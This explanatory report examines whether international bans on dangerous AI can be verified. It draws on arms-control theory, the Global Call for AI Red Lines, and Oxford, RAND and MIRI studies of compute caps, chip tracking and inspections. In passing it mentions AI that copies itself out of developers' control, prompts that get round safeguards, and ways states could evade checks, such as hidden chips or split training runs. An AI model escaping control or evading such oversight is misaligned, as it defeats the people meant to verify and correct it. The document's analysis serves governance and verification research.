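# Can Bans on Dangerous AI Be Verified? Technical and Political Obstacles up to 2026

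## What it means to say that an AI prohibition cannot be verified

An AI prohibition is a rule that forbids an AI capability, activity or use outright, whoever is responsible for it. Campaigners and diplomats often call such a rule a red line. Ordinary regulation, by contrast, lets a company go ahead once it has met certain conditions. Some prohibitions are already law, such as the ban on public social scoring in the European Union's AI Act. Prohibitions agreed between states are much rarer. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

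Critics often object that a ban on dangerous AI "cannot be verified", meaning that no government could tell whether a rival was complying. People use the phrase for different complaints. An engineer may mean that no instrument would reveal a breach, while a diplomat may mean that a good enough instrument exists but no army would allow it on its bases. More research could solve the first problem but might not solve the second.

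### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly, the civil-society groups French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at launch, and by mid-2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former head of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, and a few senior people at AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

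The campaign for AI red lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' own list of next steps is more modest. By the same date, they foresee either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that opens talks on a treaty. The deadline could therefore mean either that rules are in operation or that talks are under way. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It does say that a treaty should contain a list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it. It suggests that an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, could do the checking.

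With three months left, the same two groups and a partner organisation published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which recalled the deadline and urged governments to open negotiations "now" on thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A day later, he told the Security Council that cooperation would have to include common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

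### What the proposals would forbid

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's performance. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, a process called inference. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe data, algorithms and compute as the three ingredients of AI. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run models, and the calculation done on them. They think compute is the easiest of the three to control, because chips are physical objects, while data and code are easy to copy. They estimate that the largest models at the time required tens of thousands of advanced chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

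Some proposals would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, on the theory that the largest models bring many of the worst risks. The Global Call's examples do not include such a cap. Its organisers came closer in the 2026 statement, which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until someone can do it safely, with a common threshold that independent experts verify. In it, they object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits.

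Other proposals would ban systems based on what they can do. The Global Call's examples include AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, and AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Bans on use restrict the people who deploy a system rather than the system itself. They would prohibit letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, using it for mass surveillance, and deploying bots that pass themselves off as human.

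The same risk can be addressed by a ban on use or a ban on behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of surveillance. Under a ban on use, a system may be capable of surveillance, but nobody may use it for that. Under a ban on behaviour, developers must build the system so that it will not carry out surveillance, even when a user instructs it to. The two bans need different evidence. To check the first, an inspector would look into what a police force did last year, for example, while to check the second she would test the software.

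Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are on the Global Call's list of forbidden uses. They deserve separate treatment because armies own them and the software runs inside a drone or missile. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban their use against people and restrict them to military objectives, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The magazine also reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. From outside, such a drone may look the same as one that a pilot steers all the way.

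### How a check works

Verification, in the definition that Harack and colleagues use, is any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It normally runs through four steps:

1. Declare. Each party lists what the agreement covers, for example its data centres and the chips in them.
2. Observe. The other parties, or an international body, gather evidence of their own.
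3. Compare. They look for gaps between the declaration and the evidence.
4. Judge. They decide whether a gap amounts to a violation, and how much doubt they can live with.

The last step, judging compliance, is partly political. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, testified in 1988 about a missile treaty with the Soviet Union that absolute, 100 percent verification does not exist, but that the treaty's layers of procedures would be adequate. Judging also requires a clear definition of what is banned. The OECD essay contrasts self-replication with "power-seeking". Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a tester knows roughly what to look for. Power-seeking is much vaguer, and could be read to include a persuasive answer, or a program that acquires more computing power for a harmless task its user gave it. Without an agreed definition, inspectors could see everything and still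 not know whether they had found a violation.

Declarations are also hard to check for completeness. An inspector can confirm that a declared data centre matches its description, but no visit can prove that there is no undeclared one elsewhere. The usual remedy is to count something scarce, such as chips. If inspectors know roughly how many chips a country has, then the more of the chips' work they can account for, the less capacity remains for hidden work.

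A state can monitor another without its consent, using satellites, intelligence and other methods known in arms control as "national technical means". Such monitoring was enough for the naval treaties of the early twentieth century because nobody could hide the building of a fleet. For AI, satellites can find a large data centre and give some indication of its power supply, but Harack and colleagues judge that outsiders cannot reliably learn the details of what its chips calculate.

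That requires the host's cooperation. The host may agree to on-site inspections or let devices in a facility report on the work done there. Managed access is a compromise in which the rules let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. A check's intrusiveness is how much it reveals beyond whether the host is complying, and an intrusive check can seriously harm the host. For example, inspectors counting warheads at a base may also learn where the base is weak. Arms-control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off and have modelled it formally.

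### Four obstacles and a test

Verification is technically infeasible when no available method would detect a violation reliably enough, even with full access. The clearest case is a promise about intentions, which leaves no evidence to find. A more practical case concerns behaviour. The OECD essay asks whether developers can prove that a system built on a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, will not cross a given red line, and answers that "probably they cannot". Even the developer, who holds the weights, often cannot trace why a model gives a particular output, and users keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards, so a good score on ordinary tests is weak evidence that the system will never cross the line. But such a proof would have to cover every future input. Detecting that a system has already crossed the line is easier, so violations of a ban could be detectable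 even if compliance cannot be proved in advance.

Verification is politically infeasible when a method would work but at least one party, such as a defence ministry or a company with trade secrets, refuses the access the method needs.

People often mistake two other situations for these. In one, engineers could build a method but nobody has. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which data centres would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that let a data owner prove later that the data has not changed, without revealing it in the meantime. The sensitive checks would then run in a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard jointly and which would release only the results. The researchers guess that the special hardware might take as little as several months of focused work and the whole system a few years, but they concede that the difficulty, cost and time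 of deploying it at scale are open questions. To negotiators, this situation looks just like technical infeasibility because there is no working check to offer, but resolving it requires funding rather than a scientific discovery.

In the other situation, a government would refuse the limit even if it were perfectly verifiable. The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 seem to be an example. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, while arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. The conference settled for two more years of discussion. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. If that is right, no improvement in inspection would have changed their vote. But this is an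 interpretation of their motives, and a government that fears inspectors might well vote the same way.

Three questions distinguish the four cases. They have to be asked separately for each party and each limit, because the answers for China may not apply to France.

1. Would full access answer the question of compliance?
2. Would the party grant the access that the check needs?
3. Would it then accept the limit?

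| Obstacle | Full access would answer | Party would grant access | Party would accept the limit | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical infeasibility | No | Makes no difference | Perhaps | A new method, or a limit that leaves more traces |
| Method not yet built | Not with today's tools | Perhaps | Perhaps | Money and time |
| Political infeasibility | Yes | No | Yes, with a check it could tolerate | A less intrusive check |
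| Unwanted limit | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | No | A change in what the party wants |

The third question is the hardest to answer from outside, and it is worth asking even after a government has clearly refused access. A government that dislikes a limit has every reason to refuse inspectors, and "we cannot verify it" is easier to say in public than "we do not want it". Suppose a check imposed no burden and revealed only whether the government was complying. A government that would still refuse it objects to the limit rather than to the inspections.

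Not every prohibition needs to be verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and great powers accepted that partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. How strict verification must be depends on how much harm undetected cheating would do.

### A cap on training runs

Suppose two governments agree that nobody on their territory will train a model using more than a certain amount of compute. Each declares its data centres, its chips and its large training runs. The other side looks for undeclared sites by satellite, sends inspectors to count chips, and compares the records with the amount of computing those chips could have done.

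In a hypothetical case, 100,000 declared chips running for 90 days can do 9 million chip-days of work. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of that, 450,000 chip-days remain, which is the work of 5,000 chips over the whole period. If the cap is well above this remainder, the declared chips cannot have hidden a forbidden run, but if it is below, the inspectors have to account for more of the chips' work.

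A state could evade the count by making or buying chips in secret, or by splitting one training run across many sites or into a thousand small jobs that each look harmless. Developers have already trained large models across several data centres, so Harack and colleagues assume that splitting will work with little loss. Inspectors would then have to tell whether jobs run at different places and times belong to the same model. The Oxford researchers suggest testing a random sample of the small jobs, which should be enough to catch cheating on the scale that matters.

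Full access would plausibly let inspectors verify a ban at declared sites if they could read the code and follow the jobs, although labour and secret chips would leave some doubt. Yet the same study rates rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The difference arises largely because the study assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same kind of chips, so any check must protect their secrets. On this view, there is not yet a check narrow enough for such a host to accept.

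Political feasibility depends partly on the available tools. A government that would never let foreign inspectors read its code might let a sealed device report that no run had exceeded the cap. Its refusal to admit inspectors could make verification politically infeasible in 2026 but no longer be an obstacle a few years later, once someone had built the device, even if the government's attitude had not changed.

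A government that expects to gain from training larger models than its rivals has a reason to refuse a verified cap on training compute, however discreet the monitoring device. Another government might refuse because it doubts the cap would work. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, so after some years a cap could fail to prevent dangerous models even if everyone complied with it.

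## What arms-control theory says about inspection and secrecy

Political scientists were studying the conflict between inspection and secrecy long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. They began by asking why rivals rarely negotiate the outcome that their arms race would produce, when in principle they could do so and save the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

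The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state that is not arming can prove it by letting its rival inspect. They ask why states so often refuse inspections.

### One state arms, the other watches

Their model has two states that dispute something they can divide, such as territory. One of them, the builder, might arm. The other, the monitor, can watch the builder and respond. Each round runs in the same order:

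1. The monitor makes the builder an offer, or else takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own.
2. The builder opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, the builder decides whether to invest in arms. An attempt costs money and works only some of the time, but when it works, everyone knows at once.
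4. When an attempt fails, the monitor may still find out about it. The chance is higher if the builder is open.

Without an agreement, the builder arms, because an armed state gets better offers. The monitor tolerates this, arms in turn or attacks, depending on the costs. The builder also stays closed, because an open state does worse in a fight. It isn't trying to hide its weapons, since both sides already know that it will arm, as Coe and Vaynman explain in an online appendix.

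In a deal, the builder promises not to arm and the monitor makes better offers in return, which it withdraws if it catches the builder cheating. The builder will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm works, k is what the attempt costs, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt. G is what the builder gains by being armed rather than caught. S is the surplus the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, and δ, which is below 1, discounts payoffs in the next round. The left side is the largest reward the monitor could offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that a cheat would lose it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

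The inequality gives a minimum value for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies alone can meet it, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. If not, the builder has to allow inspections. The minimum rises with the gain from cheating. A limit of zero nuclear weapons therefore needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons change the balance far more when there should be none. By the same reasoning, a complete ban on a dangerous AI capability would need closer checks than a generous cap.

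An "open" deal must also be safe for the builder. If what inspectors learn makes attacking or out-arming the builder worth more to the monitor than keeping the deal, the builder has good reason to refuse. The monitor's need for assurance therefore sets a minimum level of openness, and the builder's safety sets a maximum. No deal exists when the minimum is above the maximum. When inspections leak nothing useful, there is no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is always possible, even if cheating would quickly bring a decisive weapon. Detection never has to be perfect, because the builder is better off inside the deal than outside it.

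They also assume that inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would be certain to detect cheating, so the model leaves out cases where detection is technically infeasible. This assumption is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for the behaviour of software. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) draws a comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage, but inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron readings. An AI model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of whether it will, for example, escalate a conflict. The theory is a better guide to a ban on something an inspector could recognise, such as an oversized training run.

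### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Spying alone was not enough, because Iraq had already hidden the extent of its nuclear programme once. Thorough inspection could have settled the matter, as the Iraq Survey Group did at modest cost after the 2003 invasion, despite an insurgency. But inspecting thoroughly before the war meant entering Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected his life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents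 to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sensitive sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but this is hard to establish. They treat American hostility as largely a response to the weapons, but if Washington wanted Saddam gone anyway, no inspection would have satisfied it. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

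The interwar case offers a clearer comparison, because the same governments agreed to limit some weapons but not others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without providing for inspection. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because conscripts could quickly swell an army and factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it had worked. But Britain had promised to protect France from German attack, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want inspections to show the French the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried about what Japan might learn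 about the defences in the Philippines. Negotiators reached no agreement on air or land forces.

Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War arms talks that failed with later talks on similar weapons that succeeded. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from above. The INF talks began with an American proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such visits to their own plants either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The Soviet leadership also concluded that the military's objections had more to do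 with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting its strength. Both the sensor and the Soviet leaders' new view of what inspections put at risk contributed to the treaty.

### Where AI data centres fall

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, based on a technology's physical form, how engineers develop it, where armies deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector examining a technology with many uses will see a lot that is unrelated to the agreement.

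They sorted 24 weapons technologies in this way. A few changed category over time, which produced 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites (2 episodes): agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery and others (16 episodes): many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material, chemical weapons and others (6 episodes): some agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites from 1970 (5 episodes): almost no agreements |

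Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall in this cell, and talks on banning them failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspecting spacecraft might have resolved such doubts, but the Reagan administration judged that it would expose military and commercial secrets. It is just as hard to tell whether a nuclear plant's purpose is civilian or military, but nuclear plants have few other uses. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they raised no broader security concerns, and the country accepted inspection.

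The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has such serious verification problems, but that is a generous reading of an exception.

They also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting military missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts based their confidence on these differences rather than on better satellites. Vaynman co-wrote both studies, and both explanations may be right. The explanation based on visible differences is less encouraging for AI, because better satellites help little where there is no outward difference to see.

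Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone and that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect the differences between military and civilian systems to lie deep in the source code, which governments will not disclose for fear of exposing other forces and products. This is a forecast rather than a finding from their data, which exclude technologies that only enable or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors. They explain that including these would have biased the results in the theory's favor, since states had little to gain from limiting them.

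Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, is less categorical in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He places the largest computing clusters somewhere between fixed missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is large and visible, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of one training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

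Where a data centre falls therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. A ban on large undeclared clusters resembles the naval treaties, since inspectors mainly have to find and count big objects. A ban on certain computations inside a declared cluster is much closer to the dead zone. A cap on all large training runs, civilian and military, would be easier to verify than that in one respect, because inspectors would not need to know what a run was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years. Governments could have banned all mechanised vehicles so that inspectors did not have to tell tanks from tractors, but this would have harmed the economy badly. A general cap on AI training would also burden civilian users.

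For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, so that states watch for the effects of forbidden actions. States can then respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a ban on mass surveillance but may be too late if an AI system copies itself out of its developers' control.

### An invented example

An agreement needs at least one level of access that both lets the monitoring state detect violations reliably enough and keeps the security loss low enough for the host to accept.

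Suppose two governments are discussing a cap on training runs and have three levels of access to choose from. All the numbers here are invented. The monitoring state demands at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run, and the host will accept a loss of no more than 40 on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100.

| Access | Chance of detection | Security loss | Detection at least 90%? | Loss at most 40? |
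|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and satellite images | 30% | 5 | No | Yes |
| Chip counts and power records | 70% | 30 | No | Yes |
| Full access to code and logs | 95% | 60 | Yes | No |

No level works. The obstacle is political, since full access would be enough and the host refuses it.

If engineers built a device that read the code and logs inside the data centre and released only a verdict, the chance of detection would stay at 95 percent, but the loss would fall from 60 to 35. The third level would then meet both demands, and a deal would be possible. Coe and Vaynman mention an older way to get the same effect, a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. This works if both sides trust the inspectorate to report cheating and keep spies out. Iraq had reason to doubt that its inspectors would keep spies out.

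Next, suppose the monitoring state raises its demand to 99 percent. The best available level detects only 95 percent, so the deal fails again, and it would fail even if the host no longer cared about its secrets. The higher demand has made the obstacle technical, though the device and the host's attitude are unchanged.

A demand of 99 percent may be sensible if a single hidden run could bring lasting dominance, but it may also be a way to refuse a deal without saying so. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but politicians choose among them. They did so in the 1963 test-ban talks, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

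Longer forbidden runs are easier to catch. If a run lasted long enough for inspectors to have two independent chances of catching it, inspectors at the middle level would detect it 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the second inspection did the host no extra harm, the two governments could then agree on the original terms without any new device. Battleships were easy to limit partly because they took so long to build. A training run that lasts a few months gives inspectors less time, and if both inspections would miss the same things, the second adds nothing.

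### Better analysis, better spying

Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, though neither has to stop training. Each side would use software to search the other's records for undeclared runs, but the same software can also analyse everything else in the data. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and publications, even a narrow report could reveal a development schedule.

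According to Daley, this sets off a loop. The host fears such inferences and restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting it takes more intrusive checks, which make the host more fearful. A better monitoring tool can therefore make agreement harder. Vaynman had earlier raised the same question about AI, small satellites and other new technologies in a seminar described in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

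In the invented example, suppose better software raises detection at the middle level from 70 to 92 percent. If the loss there rises from 30 to 38, a deal becomes possible, but if it rises to 45, there is still no deal. Daley is therefore right that better analysis does not guarantee an agreement, but its effect depends on whether detection or the loss grows faster, and he measures neither. Past cases are mixed. Satellites helped make SALT I possible, and the INF sensor revealed little beyond the answer to one question, but in Iraq, intelligence agencies exploited the inspections.

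One of his points does suggest that leakage could grow faster. A rival can store compliance data and analyse it again years later with better tools, so the host has to guess what future systems will be able to infer. The same data is mostly useful for catching violations soon after it is collected. But much of the leakage would happen without any agreement, since satellites and spies collect their own data and the same software would analyse it. A host deciding whether to sign should therefore count only the extra loss that inspections cause.

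Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Designers would separate information about compliance from the rest of the data, and the host could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Engineers have begun testing privacy-preserving tools for this purpose.

### When the rival does not want the limit

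Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the main problem is not monitoring. In his account, Russia and China build weapons to overturn an international order that the United States wants to preserve, and no inspection scheme can resolve that conflict. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official and now vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States needs no arms treaty with Britain, for example, and in Trachtenberg's view the treaties it signed with Moscow brought cheating and a Soviet build-up.

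In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. He thinks the great powers are not, partly because nothing since the Cuban Missile Crisis has frightened their leaders enough. He adds that each side fears that if it looks eager, the other will demand concessions elsewhere.

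Hostility alone does not refute Coe and Vaynman's argument, because their model already assumes two states with opposing aims. Arming costs money, so they argue that even bitter rivals gain by agreeing on the outcome and avoiding the expense. A government that believes in military superiority should still prefer to have it cheaply. The Cold War is also evidence against a strict reading of Gray's remark, since the superpowers signed SALT I and the INF Treaty while still adversaries.

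The answer is weaker for AI. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming is only an expense, and weapons are useful only for getting better offers. A large AI model also earns money and helps with research, so a government that accepts a cap gives up something it would want even if it had no rivals. The surplus S therefore shrinks and may disappear. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, when discussing a ban on mechanised vehicles, that their model leaves out losses to the civilian economy.

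They also assume that the monitor can offer the builder enough in return for its restraint. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published their paper, holds that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain by slowing everyone else down. If that is right, China would have to offer the United States something in return for a cap. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a sufficient offer always exists as long as inspections leak nothing, however decisive the weapon. Daley, however, thinks that a leader who expects a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to join. The disagreement is over whether any concession could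 be worth as much as winning the race, and whether the leader would trust its rival to keep providing it.

### Reading a refusal from outside

Theory can show which combinations of demands would rule out a deal, but the numbers needed to apply it to a real negotiation are not public. Coe and Vaynman could reconstruct them for past cases because they had cabinet papers, memoirs and captured tapes. Even the participants can be wrong about them. The Soviet leadership changed its estimate of how damaging inspections would be between the first INF talks and the second, and American officials misread Saddam's motives for years.

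Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology affects the prospects of an agreement when all else is equal, and five episodes in the dead zone are weak evidence for predicting a sixth. Both theories treat the state as the owner of the secrets, but private companies own many of the data centres that an AI agreement would cover. As Daley points out, laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers and intelligence agencies would all have to carry out an agreement, and each has different things to hide. A government might accept an inspection that its leading AI company would fight, or the reverse.

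The best evidence of why a government refused a check is how it responds when the offer changes. If it accepts the check once it reveals less, as Moscow did in the 1980s, then secrecy was at least part of its objection. Even if it refuses a check that reveals almost nothing, its motive remains uncertain, because it may not trust the device.

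## What engineering studies say can be checked, prohibition by prohibition

Between November 2024 and July 2025, three groups of researchers studied which checks on AI are possible, what access each would need and how long the missing parts would take to develop. A 2024 survey by Wasil and colleagues had already covered ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. The later groups looked more closely at how such methods would work together and how a determined state might evade them. None of the three tested a working system, so their findings are informed estimates.

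### How the researchers reached their conclusions

Harack and colleagues reviewed work in cryptography, machine learning and international relations, and exchanged ideas informally with people from different fields. They wanted conclusions that would survive changes in technology and politics, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers can train a large model across many sites with little loss of efficiency.
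2. Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same compute produces far more capable models.
3. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. A future treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

They then rated six sample agreements, once as if states adopted them immediately and once after five years of serious effort. Pooling resources for a shared project was rated verifiable in both cases, as was sharing chips or knowledge of risks, within political limits. Rules on data-centre computation went from "no" to "yes", and a joint system for detecting AI emergencies from "no" to "maybe". Rules on AI-enabled weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited". Agreements that resemble older treaties did best. The text gives a shorter timeline for data centres than the five-year rating does. A crash programme might cover a few important sites in about a year,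 and a broader system would take one to three years of intense work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, adapts a framework that nuclear inspectors use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists and asked them to point out errors and omissions. Under the framework, inspectors must establish four things: that models and their outputs were produced as the host declared, that they have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained work, and that no large collection of chips is hidden elsewhere. A cheat would target the weakest part, so strong checks on the other three would not help.

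Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for these tasks:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer is meant to provide meaningful evidence by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat several. States could start the whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers will probably be open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress.

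In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, studied three tasks: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that test results are authentic. They expect most of the methods they describe to need years of development. But they think states could probably verify many agreements very soon, because inspectors with physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

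That conclusion is compatible with Harack and colleagues' "no" because Scher and Thiergart assume leaders are already committed to a deal, whereas Harack and colleagues look for checks that a suspicious army could tolerate. "Feasible" therefore means something different in each study. The three studies are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford study and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND studies.

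### Large training runs

Under a cap on training compute, finding the declared chips is the easiest part of the inspectors' work. According to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately.

Inspectors need more access to establish what the chips did. The host would keep logs, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues describe two records that would allow this. A training plan contains the data, the code, the settings and the model's starting point. A training transcript adds a record of the model as it developed. With both, inspectors could reproduce parts of the run and obtain very strong evidence that the model came from the declared process. The match may not be exact, because hardware introduces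 small random differences. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips, which reveals much less. Training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access and continuous monitoring but would not have to read any code. Harack and colleagues think that such arrangements could make a forbidden run much more expensive, perhaps a hundredfold, but probably could not enforce a true ban. They could also slow permitted work. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes for checking inference would probably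 not slow training much, though a later edit describes stronger versions as more promising.

To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, because covert data centres may be hard to detect. Tracking is easier because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of those chips. Harack and colleagues add that a country that puts more money and skilled workers into its known chip factories has less left for secret ones. But if a chip maker is based in the country under suspicion, inspectors would have to check its sales records like any other declaration.

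Scher and Thiergart think a large run could be split across sites with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might also have to monitor fairly small facilities. In March 2026, MIRI still listed distributed training and the increasing pace of algorithmic progress among the main challenges.

Better algorithms also change which chips matter. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. MIRI thinks most chips outside data centres are too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects states to revise that boundary as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues treat whether the cap still keeps out dangerous models as a separate problem from verification, since states can verify compliance with a rule that doesn't achieve its purpose.

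### Dangerous capabilities

To verify a ban on models that can help people build biological weapons, inspectors would need to test what a model can do and confirm that it is the same one the developer trained or released. Chip features called confidential computing could help confirm the model's identity. They let a chip run only code that both sides have approved, while hiding the data from the machine's operator. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon, but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

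Even if the host handed over the weights, training data and code, inspectors would struggle to prove that the model lacked a given ability. Users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release, so Harack and colleagues treat any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

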